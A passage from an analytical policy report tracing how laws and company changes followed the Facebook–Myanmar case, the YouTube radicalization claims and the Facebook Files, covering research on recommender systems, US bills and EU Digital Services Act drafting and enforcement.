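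All of this was voluntary, and the later record is mixed. After Min Aung Hlaing seized power in a coup in February 2021, Facebook banned the military altogether. A month later, the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook's page recommendations were still promoting pro-military content that broke its rules. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts containing serious hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok over a year. The group warned that reduced moderation could bring back the climate that preceded the atrocities. No law protecting users in Myanmar requires Facebook to keep its reviewers.

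Survivors of the violence got less than Facebook's users did. Refugee groups in Bangladesh asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project, but the company refused in February 2021, saying it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". Some refugees then complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, a process that relies on mediation and cannot compel payment. By September 2022 that complaint was still pending, and other Rohingya had sued the company in the United States and Britain.

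### Looking for Myanmar in the statute books

In April 2018, US senators questioned Zuckerberg about Myanmar for a few minutes in a hearing they had called mainly because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg promised to hire dozens more Burmese speakers, and no US statute on recommenders followed.

None of the 156 recitals that explain the purpose of the EU's DSA mentions Myanmar or the Rohingya. Officials or campaigners may have cited the case during the consultations before the European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, but that would show only that they knew of it. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, and by April they had added an article that lets the Commission demand special measures from the largest platforms in a crisis. The violence in Myanmar had led to no comparable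 addition in more than four years.

The link between Myanmar and regulation is a little clearer in Britain. In July 2018 the House of Commons committee on digital matters discussed Facebook's role in Myanmar in its interim report on disinformation. In February 2019 it called for an independent regulator for technology companies, and that April the government proposed a duty of care, which eventually became the Online Safety Act of 2023. But the committee had opened its inquiry early in 2017, before the army's campaign, out of concern about false news. Myanmar gave its members another argument for regulation but was probably not the reason they wanted it.

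Neither law would protect the Rohingya if the violence happened again. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks "in the Union", and the British duties cover a service's use in the United Kingdom and its effects on users there.

### Myanmar's own laws

Myanmar did regulate online speech, but mostly for the state's benefit. BSR listed the laws in force in 2018. One article of the 2013 Telecommunications Law allowed up to three years in prison for defaming or "disturbing" someone over a network, and officials increasingly used it against journalists and critics. Between June 2016 and May 2017 the authorities prosecuted at least 61 people for online speech. A 2015 marriage law protected the religion of nearly nine-tenths of the population by forbidding non-Buddhist men with Buddhist wives to insult Buddhists in speech or writing.

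The military government blocked Facebook within days of the coup because its opponents were organising there. In January 2025 it adopted a cybersecurity law that requires platforms with at least 100,000 users in the country to register, keep users' records for up to three years and hand them over when the authorities ask. Users need virtual private networks (VPNs) to get round the Facebook block, and the law punishes anyone who provides one without permission. The law makes it easier for the government to identify users, and the head of that government was the commander whom UN investigators had wanted prosecuted for genocide. The law is technically regulation that followed the harm, but counting it as such would be misleading.

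### Why so little law followed

The victims could not vote in any country able to regulate Facebook, and most lacked citizenship in Myanmar. This surely mattered, but distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide had caused birth defects mostly abroad. American parents could easily imagine taking the same pill, whereas few voters in rich countries expected Facebook to contribute to a massacre where they lived. Many observers also blamed conditions peculiar to Myanmar. One person told BSR that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem."

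The perpetrator was also a state. Myanmar's government would normally have been the first to regulate on its citizens' behalf, but its army was spreading the hatred. Foreign governments and lawyers pursued the state and its generals, and focused far less on the company that had hosted the propaganda. The UN mission's central recommendation was to investigate and prosecute the generals, and in 2019 The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice.

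No authority had both the power to regulate Facebook and a strong reason to do so for the Rohingya's sake. The United States had jurisdiction over the company, but Section 230 limited what anyone could sue it for, and American politicians were preoccupied with data privacy and Russian interference in elections. The UN Human Rights Council had a reason to act but could only report and recommend. GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement* pointed out that China would probably veto even formal UN proceedings against the generals.

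The way people described the problem in 2018 probably mattered too. Nearly everyone complained that Facebook was leaving hateful posts up, which the company could address by hiring reviewers, without any new law. Amnesty published its case against the ranking system only in September 2022, after the European Parliament had approved the DSA. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had drawn attention years before anyone attached a proposal about recommenders to it.

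Some campaigners would argue that Myanmar influenced later laws by changing what people believed platforms could do. There is some evidence for this, since Haugen cited Myanmar in her US Senate testimony in October 2021 and the British committee had cited it three years earlier. Legislators who had heard of Myanmar may have found it harder to leave hateful posts to companies' customer service departments. But this influence is difficult to test, because campaigners would have cited the worst available example whether or not it changed anyone's mind. The laws themselves offer little support for the claim, since they focus on risks to residents of the places that passed them.

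## The policy record after the YouTube radicalization claims

YouTube's critics blamed the recommender from the start, arguing that its suggestions led ordinary viewers towards extremists one video at a time. In Myanmar, by contrast, most critics complained that Facebook had left hateful posts up. The clear accusation against YouTube's recommender was not enough to produce early rules on recommenders. Governments adopted laws on extremist content between 2019 and 2021, but those laws deal with removing content and responded to a terrorist attack or to older worries about terrorism.

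### How the claim spread

Guillaume Chaslot, a software engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations at Google, wrote a program that followed the suggestions YouTube gave a viewer with no history and recorded the videos it reached. In February 2018 the Guardian reported his conclusion that the system favoured divisive and conspiratorial videos because they kept people watching. The Wall Street Journal published a similar investigation that month with his help.

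In March the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the argument famous in a New York Times essay, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". While Tufekci was watching recordings of Donald Trump's rallies for research, YouTube started to suggest and autoplay white supremacist videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci inferred that the software had learned to offer something a little more extreme each time, and wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

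In June 2019, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told the story of Caleb Cain, a young man from West Virginia who had spent years watching far-right channels and gave Roose a viewing history of about 12,000 videos. Cain also left the far right by watching YouTube, where left-wing creators had begun to answer far-right ones in the same style, so his story is less one-sided than the argument people used it to support.

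This evidence could not show how common the pattern was. Chaslot's program recorded which videos YouTube recommended but not which ones people watched, and Cain's viewing history could not show what he would have watched without the recommendations.

### YouTube's change of January 2019

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin reducing recommendations of "borderline content" and harmful misinformation, such as videos promoting miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. Human evaluators would rate videos, and the company would use the ratings to train the models that generate recommendations. The change would affect less than 1% of videos, at first only in the United States. These videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

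Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on how the recommender steered viewers towards such material. The feature came too late to have caused the change, but a year of similar coverage may well have done so.

Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States by June. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* listed more than 30 changes and reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching such content when it was recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

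Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked this from outside YouTube in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the 20 videos that YouTube suggested after the latest upload on each of about 1,100 news and information channels. A classifier then estimated what share of the most-recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories. That share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018, began falling steadily in April 2019, briefly touched 3% around the start of June, and then partly rebounded. Weighted by the popularity of the video that viewers started from, conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common in early 2020 than at the time of the January 2019 announcement.

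Chaslot was by then a leading critic of YouTube, and the program was not logged in, so it could not record personalised suggestions. The study also counted recommendations, while YouTube measured watch time, so both results could be right. Still, this is the only one of these studies that followed YouTube's recommendations through the change, and it supports the company's claim that the change had a real effect, though not on the scale the company reported.

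YouTube made the change voluntarily, as Facebook had with its changes in Myanmar, and no law would have stopped the company from reversing it. The change also made the original accusation much harder to test, because researchers who began auditing recommendations later in 2019 were studying a different system from the one Tufekci had described.

### Who moves towards the far right

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues tracked people over time using 72 million comments on 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media and three communities: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of podcasters and academics who discuss controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the openly racist "Alt-right". Of the people who commented only on the two milder communities in 2017 and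 could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had started on mainstream channels. Roughly 40% of all Alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder communities.

This is good evidence that people moved, and most of it predates YouTube's change, but it does not show why they moved. To examine the recommender, the researchers simulated a user who clicked on recommendations at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated user came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05%. But the researchers collected these recommendations between May and July 2019, after the change, and without logging in, so they declined to draw strong conclusions about the algorithm.

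In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans, on and off the site, from January 2016 to December 2019. The first three of those years fall before the change. In an average month about 0.05% of the panel mainly watched far-right news channels, and that group did not grow, though far-right channels' share of watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. Far-right videos did not become more common late in a viewing session or in longer sessions, as would be expected if the recommender were pulling people in. Heavy viewers of far-right channels were also about three times as likely as other YouTube users to read far-right websites.

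About 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, and 41% came after a page outside YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treated the 36% as the most the recommender could account for. That limit is slightly too low, because another 8% came from the homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations. The records cover only desktop computers and do not show which suggestions people ignored. They are still the strongest evidence against the critics' original claim, because they cover the years in which critics made it.

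### The search for rabbit holes

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 consenting Americans watched between July and December 2020, along with the recommendations shown beside those videos. About 15% watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, a broad category in which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The people who watched these channels most tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier.

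The researchers also gave the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" a definition, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
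| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row can support either side. One visit in 10,000 is very rare, but 3% of American adults would be several million people in under six months. The definition is also strict, since it excludes anyone whose subscription came from an earlier recommendation. Chen and colleagues call their result a lower bound and add that susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019.

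People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist ones. YouTube's 70% reduction excluded recommendations from channels people already subscribed to, so it is weak evidence about much of what this audience watched.

### Experiments with bots and altered recommendations

Audits with automated accounts have often found more extreme suggestions. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) used 100,000 such accounts and concluded that YouTube sent right-leaning users in particular towards more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the measured increase as significant but slight, and points out a weakness in the measure, which scored videos by the politics of the Twitter accounts that shared them.

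An audit of this kind lacks a comparison with what the same person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply one. They took the viewing records of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos as each person. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed rules instead: play the top suggestion, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. The difference in partisanship between the real path and a rule-following path estimates how much of the viewing came from the person's own taste:

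preference = partisanship of the real path − partisanship of the recommended path

The recommended paths were milder than what people chose under all three rules. The estimated gap was 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. It grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. In a second test, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate one. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

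The bots' rules only approximate a YouTube without recommendations, because the real viewers had also been choosing from YouTube's suggestions, and earlier suggestions may have shaped their tastes. The researchers limit their conclusion to the period after 2019.

Liu and colleagues tested how recommendations affect opinions by building a copy of YouTube's interface and recruiting 8,883 people for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four suggestions. One version of the recommender mostly suggested videos from the same side as the one just watched, and the other suggested an even split between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The slanted recommender changed what people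 watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work, mentions one exception, a slight rightward shift among conservatives.

Participants watched for less than half an hour, and the minimum wage is a much less extreme topic than white nationalism. But the experiments do rule out a recommender that quickly shifts most people's views. They also avoid the problem of the 2019 change, because the researchers made their recommender more slanted than YouTube's.

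### Where the evidence stands

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covered 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommender leads people to problematic content. Fourteen implicated the system, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. These findings can differ from the browsing records without contradicting them, because most of the 23 studies tested whether a path to problematic videos existed, while the browsing studies measured how many people took it. Only four of the 23 accounted for personalisation, and the review covered anti-vaccine videos and content unsafe for children as well as extremism.

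Later work has not revived the claim that YouTube radicalises viewers on a mass scale, but it does suggest that extreme channels matter to the people who watch them. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support groups that break the law or use violence for a cause. They then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become clearly more extreme with that of 286 who had not. The videos the first group watched contained 13% more language of grievance and 6.8% more anger. But that group's exposure to angry language fell over the year, which does not fit a steady escalation. The study also recorded only what people watched, not what YouTube suggested.

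The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the recommender was not sending large numbers of people to extremists after 2019. The evidence for 2016 to 2018 points the same way but is weaker. YouTube may still have done real damage to a small number of susceptible people, which surveys of a thousand participants would struggle to detect, and even a small number is serious when the harm is terrorism.

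### Christchurch and the laws on removal

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Copies also spread on YouTube and other sites.

Australia, the gunman's home country, reacted first. Its Senate introduced and passed the Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act on 3 April, and the House of Representatives passed it the next day, shortly before an election campaign and without a committee inquiry. The act covers recordings of terrorism, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and kidnapping made by the perpetrators or their accomplices. Companies must remove such material quickly and report it to the police if the crime took place in Australia. A company that fails to remove it can be fined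 up to 10% of its annual turnover.

The act covers videos like the one from Christchurch but barely addresses the complaint about YouTube. A platform could recommend racist lectures to the same viewer every day for years without violating the act, because the lectures would not be recordings that perpetrators made of their own crimes.

New Zealand's parliament acted nearly as fast, but on guns, banning most semi-automatic weapons on 10 April with a single vote against. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France addressed online content on 15 May, when they launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Governments and companies, including Google, signed up. The companies promised to review algorithms that might drive users towards terrorist content and to make changes where this happened. No other official response to the attack reflects the radicalization claim as clearly,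 but the Call is a voluntary pledge that nobody can enforce.

The European Commission proposed the EU's regulation on terrorist content online in September 2018, before the Christchurch attack, after years of concern about Islamic State propaganda. The European Parliament voted on its first version a month after Christchurch, but the institutions agreed on a text only in December 2020, following new attacks in France and Vienna. They adopted it in April 2021, and it has applied since June 2022. Its main rule gives a platform one hour to remove or block terrorist content after an order from a national authority. Platforms that terrorists use heavily must also take further measures, such as better tools for finding and reporting such content. These may include changes to a platform's recommender, but the regulation does not require them. The EU put its rules on recommenders in the DSA, which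 the Commission proposed separately.

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry published its report on the attack in December 2020. The gunman told the commission that YouTube was a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him than extreme right-wing websites, and the commission found that the evidence of his internet use was consistent with this. His was the most serious case so far in support of the radicalization claim. The finding does not show whether he reached the videos through recommendations, searches, subscriptions or links from elsewhere, and the browsing studies suggest that all of these are common.

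Ardern promised to raise the finding directly with YouTube's leadership. In November 2021, New Zealand passed a law on online content that made it a crime to livestream objectionable material and allowed officials to order its removal. The law left recommendations as a matter between the government and the company, although New Zealand had a strong reason to regulate them.

### The bills in Congress

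In October 2019 US Senator John Thune, a Republican, introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act with bipartisan support. It would have required large platforms to tell users when an algorithm used personal data they had not knowingly provided for that purpose, and to offer a version that did not use such data. The bill would have left the default feed unchanged, and it was based on the idea that people should know about personalisation, whether or not it radicalised them. It died in committee when that Congress ended in January 2021. Thune reintroduced it that year without success, and senators later added a version of it to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

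The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act came closer to the accusation against YouTube. Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced it in October 2020. It would have removed Section 230's protection from large platforms whose algorithms had amplified content directly relevant to certain lawsuits over international terrorism or violations of civil rights. Simple orderings that a user could easily understand, such as chronological ones, would have kept the protection. The bill expired after less than three months. Its sponsors tried again in March 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and a House subcommittee discussed it at a hearing that December, but it never reached a committee vote. (The Supreme Court later considered the same legal question in Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos, and decided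 the case without answering it.)

Sponsors of other bills in 2019 disagreed about what was wrong with recommenders. Senator Josh Hawley proposed to ban autoplay and endless scrolling because he considered them addictive. Representative Louie Gohmert, who complained that platforms were hiding conservative views, wanted to end legal protection for services that showed posts out of chronological order. His bill would have affected nearly every recommender in the country. Neither bill passed.

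### Disputed science or an incidental claim

Disagreement among researchers does not explain this record well. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act appeared two months after Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had reported strong evidence of migration to the far right, and well before the first browsing study. The research available during that Congress mostly favoured the critics, judging by Yesilada and Lewandowsky's review, whose search for studies ended in December 2020. Neither bill got far enough for members to reject it on the evidence, and Congress enacts only about 2% of the bills its members introduce, so the failure of any one of them needs little explanation. The dispute may have mattered more after 2021, when companies could point to studies in their favour, but the bills had already stalled once by then.

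The other explanation is that the attack supplied the urgency and the claim about recommenders was incidental. Most of the evidence for Australia supports this. Its law dealt with the widely seen video of the attack and passed 20 months before the Royal Commission linked the gunman to YouTube. Australia had no comparable draft before the attack, so this is one of the few laws in this record that a harm seems to have caused outright. The EU regulation fits neither explanation, since it was proposed before the attack and still took two years after it to become law.

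The Christchurch Call's drafters thought algorithms important enough to include, but the document was not binding, probably because it is much easier to agree that a video of a massacre should come down than to agree on what a recommender should do. A regulator can check within an hour whether a video is gone. To check whether a platform is steering people towards extremism, the regulator would need data that only the platform has and a definition of extremism that companies and courts would accept.

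YouTube's own change in January 2019 may also have weakened the case for a law. By the time the first bill appeared, the company had been reporting large reductions for months, and a legislator who didn't want to act could cite them. But the change came before the attack, the bills and nearly all the large studies, so it is the response most plausibly caused by bad publicity about the recommender.

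## The policy record after the Facebook Files

Critics of YouTube and of Facebook's role in Myanmar had to rely mostly on evidence from outside the companies, but the Facebook Files gave legislators a company's own research. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic misinformation at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents before leaving in May 2021 and passed them to the Wall Street Journal, US regulators and Congress. The Journal began publishing on 13 September. Haugen gave up her anonymity on 3 October and testified to a US Senate subcommittee two days later. The European Parliament gave the DSA its final approval in July 2022, but most of the law's rules on recommenders were already in drafts written before the leak.

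### What the documents showed

In January 2018 Facebook adopted ranking weights that heavily favoured comments, under the name "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer together, but in memos published by Hagey and Horwitz, staff warned that it rewarded outrage. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health information but was slow to extend it to other topics. Two weeks before the first Facebook Files article appeared, the company announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

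Other documents described XCheck, a programme that gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users a separate review before moderators acted on their posts. Some accounts were exempt from enforcement altogether. By 2020 the programme covered at least 5.8 million users, although Facebook had told the public that its rules applied to everyone. Facebook replied that XCheck was a second check against mistaken removals and said it was already fixing the programme's flaws.

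The Instagram research got the most attention. "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," one slide from 2019 read. A later slide put the figure at 32%, but only among girls who already felt bad about their bodies. In a survey of just over 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

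Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied on 26 September that the Journal had misread the surveys. She said some of the work drew on only 40 teenagers and was meant to guide product design. The company had asked girls about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For every problem except body image, girls who had it were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The suicide figures amounted to about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed.

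Raychoudhury was right that many readers had applied a figure for girls with body-image problems to all girls. But 1% of Instagram's teenage users would still be a great many people. A survey that asks teenagers what causes their feelings is weak evidence of either harm or benefit, so it cannot show that Instagram helped with the other 11 problems. The surveys are much better evidence that Facebook's staff believed there was a problem and told their managers.

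One almost immediate response came on 27 September, when Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. US legislators and attorneys general had been criticizing the plans for months.

### European rules drafted before the leak

The European Commission's original proposal for the DSA, *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act) and amending Directive 2000/31/EC* (2020), dates from 15 December 2020, nine months before the first Facebook Files article. It already contained the final act's yearly risk assessments and data access for researchers, along with independent audits. A clause relevant to XCheck would have required platforms to enforce their own rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner.

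The proposal also had an article on recommenders, which required only the largest platforms to explain their feeds and offer a version without profiling. In February 2021 the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), asked for more safeguards on recommenders. In May the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2021) called the provision a welcome step that did not go far enough. *Digital Services Act Proposal* (2021), by the American digital-rights group EFF, praised the Commission for regulating companies' processes instead of users' speech.

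Christel Schaldemose, the Danish Social Democrat who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, took up some of these requests in a draft of 28 May 2021. One amendment widened the legal definition of a recommender system from software that suggests content to software that also prioritises and ranks it, and its justification credits the supervisor. As ARTICLE 19 noted that June, the draft would also have turned profiling off by default on all online platforms, so users would have to opt in. Recommenders were not Schaldemose's only priority, and perhaps not her main one. Agence Europe's headline was *DSA, Christel Schaldemose wants to go further in fight against illegal services*.

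The default setting would have been a much bigger change than anything on recommenders in the final act, because few people change a default, but it was dropped. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*, which quotes the news site Euractiv, reports that the negotiators settled for something close to the Commission's original requirement, a single option without profiling on the largest platforms. The most ambitious rule on recommenders was drafted before Haugen spoke and was dropped despite her testimony.

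### What Haugen may have added

Haugen spoke to five committees of the European Parliament on 8 November 2021. She defended the draft Digital Services Act, wanted it strengthened, and praised its focus on systems over individual posts. The Czech liberal Dita Charanzová said the draft would already force Facebook to rebuild a unit like the one Haugen had worked in (Rogal, 2021, *EU’s Digital Services Act has potential to be a global gold standard*). Charanzová had helped write one of the reports Parliament used in 2020 to ask the Commission for new rules.

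Members of the European Parliament mostly credited Haugen with adding momentum. DW's *Facebook under fire* (2021) quotes Alexandra Geese, a German Green who was negotiating the act, as saying that it would allow legislators "to be more ambitious in the rules they set". Geese told Fortune that Haugen had strengthened the case for a strong law, especially because she was an American insider (Walt (2021), in *‘Create a game changer for the world’*). In the European Parliament's *Facebook Files*, the committee's chair, Anna Cavazzini, said that the documents proved "what we have suspected for years". These members all wanted a strict law before they met Haugen and had good reason to emphasise her support, and none of them named a clause that she had changed.

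The hearing delayed the timetable rather than speeding it up. Walt reported that it displaced a vote on the DSA that was planned for the same day and might have exposed divisions among the members. Technology companies were meanwhile spending more than €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, and Geese described their efforts as "extremely intense".

*What Frances Haugen's revelations mean for the Digital Services Act*, by the campaign group Avaaz, gives a less flattering picture of Parliament after the leak. Avaaz complained that the latest compromise text limited the duty to assess amplification to illegal content, which would have excluded most of what Haugen had described, and that members had removed references to sanctions from the article on reducing risks. Avaaz was lobbying and had reason to present the text as in danger, but its complaint suggests that Haugen's support helped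 prevent a weaker law as well as encouraging a stronger one.

Comparing the proposal with the final act gives a rough idea of what she could have influenced.

| Subject | Proposal of December 2020 | Act of 2022 | Likely origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the feed | Largest platforms give the main parameters | Nearly all platforms give them, and explain why some count for more | Already tabled: in the May 2021 draft |
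| Feed without profiling | Largest platforms offer one | The same | Already tabled |
| Duty to protect minors | No separate article | Platforms open to minors must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security | Plausibly Haugen, among others |
| Advertising to minors based on profiling | Allowed | Banned | Elsewhere: an earlier campaign against tracking |
| Risks to health and minors | Named mainly where someone manipulates the service | Named whatever the cause, along with mental and physical well-being | Plausibly Haugen |
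| Moderators for each language | No figures required | Largest platforms publish staff numbers by EU language | Plausibly Haugen |
| Crisis measures | Voluntary protocols | The Commission can demand action | Elsewhere: the war in Ukraine |

The evidence supports only a plausible link between the Facebook Files and the three changes. Any of them may have started in the large set of amendments that several committees had tabled, which Penfrat (2021) described for the campaign network EDRi that October. The timing and subject fit at least for the change on well-being. Members questioned Haugen about teenagers' mental health, according to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, and the final act's explanatory recitals mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction.

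Legislators did not adopt some of Haugen's most specific advice. She wanted individuals inside companies to answer personally for their decisions and suggested limiting how many times people could reshare a post, but the act does neither. She also warned that auditors paid by Facebook would go easy on it in the hope of being hired again. Under the act, platforms still choose and pay their auditors, though the final text bars fees that depend on the result and limits any one firm to ten consecutive years.

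The record is consistent with a scandal that changed some details of a law already on its way. One of those changes turned out to matter a good deal, because the Commission's main cases on addictive design rest on harm to users' physical and mental well-being, a risk that the proposal did not name. The Commission might have based the same cases on the rights of the child, which the proposal did cover, but that would have been harder where the users were adults.

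### Bills in Congress, 2021 and 2022

The United States had no equivalent draft. The Senate subcommittee that heard Haugen held four hearings on social media and young people between 30 September and 8 December 2021. It questioned witnesses from Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, and finally the head of Instagram. Senator Amy Klobuchar called Haugen the catalyst for action.

The most direct legislative response was the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which four senior House Democrats introduced ten days after Haugen's Senate testimony. It would have removed Section 230's protection from a platform that knowingly or recklessly used personal data to recommend content, if the recommendation materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury. The bill exempted services with fewer than five million monthly visitors, search results, and feeds that did not use personal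 data. To win, a plaintiff would still have had to prove the injury, its cause and the company's state of mind.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had welcomed the EU's focus on process, opposed the bill because it expected platforms to avoid lawsuits by suppressing lawful posts. The bill's lead sponsor, Frank Pallone, chaired the committee responsible for it, but the bill got a hearing on 1 December 2021 and never received a vote. The committee instead spent much of 2022 on a general privacy bill, which it approved by 53 votes to 2 that July, but the full House never voted on it.

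Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Klobuchar published a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2021. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would have approved research projects, and platforms would have had to supply the data. A company that refused would have risked losing some of its Section 230 protection. The idea came largely from Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who had tried for years to get Facebook's data to academics through voluntary agreements, so this proposal, too, predated the scandal. The senators introduced the bill only in December 2022, two weeks before that Congress ended. They reintroduced it in 2023, and it expired again.

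Other bills from early 2022 went no further. Representative Lori Trahan's Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act would have created a new bureau at the Federal Trade Commission to supervise risk assessments, much as the EU planned. The Social Media NUDGE Act, from Klobuchar and the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would have had scientists study ways to slow the spread of harmful posts, such as prompts to read an article before sharing it. KOSA, which dates from the same months, remained under consideration longer.

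None of these bills became law, although legislators in Europe and America were reacting to the same documents in the same weeks. The EU's nine-month head start is the simplest explanation for the difference in outcome, but it cannot be the only one, because Congress had years afterwards to catch up. American legislators also had to deal with Section 230 and the First Amendment, and they needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

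### Whether companies stopped looking

In a note to staff on 5 October 2021, Zuckerberg argued that attacking companies for studying their effects would teach them that it was safer not to do such research. The argument was self-serving but also a reasonable prediction. The documents had done so much damage because Facebook employed good researchers and let them write frankly.

Soon after the Facebook Files, Facebook limited access to some internal discussion groups on safety and elections, which had been open to most employees. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave documents to Congress, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers began to screen research on sensitive subjects, including children's safety in virtual reality, and sometimes blocked it or had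 it changed. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

Meta's count of approved studies does not refute the main allegation, because it does not show what the researchers could ask or write down. But the problem may predate the leak. According to a court filing by American school districts, Meta abandoned a study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

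The incentive also applies to companies that never had a leak. Any firm that watched Facebook in 2021 could see that a written finding of harm might appear in a newspaper and later in a lawsuit, as the files did when dozens of US states sued Meta in 2023. The DSA counters this by requiring the largest platforms to produce a risk assessment and by letting the Commission demand internal data. This can work only if the Commission penalises empty assessments, which it started to do in 2026.

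### Enforcement up to December 2026

The DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat then offered European users versions of their feeds that did not use profiling. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and opened cases against TikTok and Meta within the next five months.

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
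|---|---|---|
| X: illegal content, disinformation, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine for transparency breaches; no decision on ranking |
| TikTok: addictive design, "rabbit holes", minors | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 |
| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching | April 2024 | Closed in August 2024; TikTok withdrew the rewards |
| Meta: addictive design, minors | May 2024 | Preliminary findings in 2026 |
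| Temu: illegal goods | October 2024 | €200 million fine; action plan accepted |

The smallest of these cases led to the quickest product change. TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain, let users earn points for watching videos and exchange the points for vouchers. After the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok stopped them within days, and in August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. The feature was new and easy to remove, and TikTok's main feed did not depend on it.

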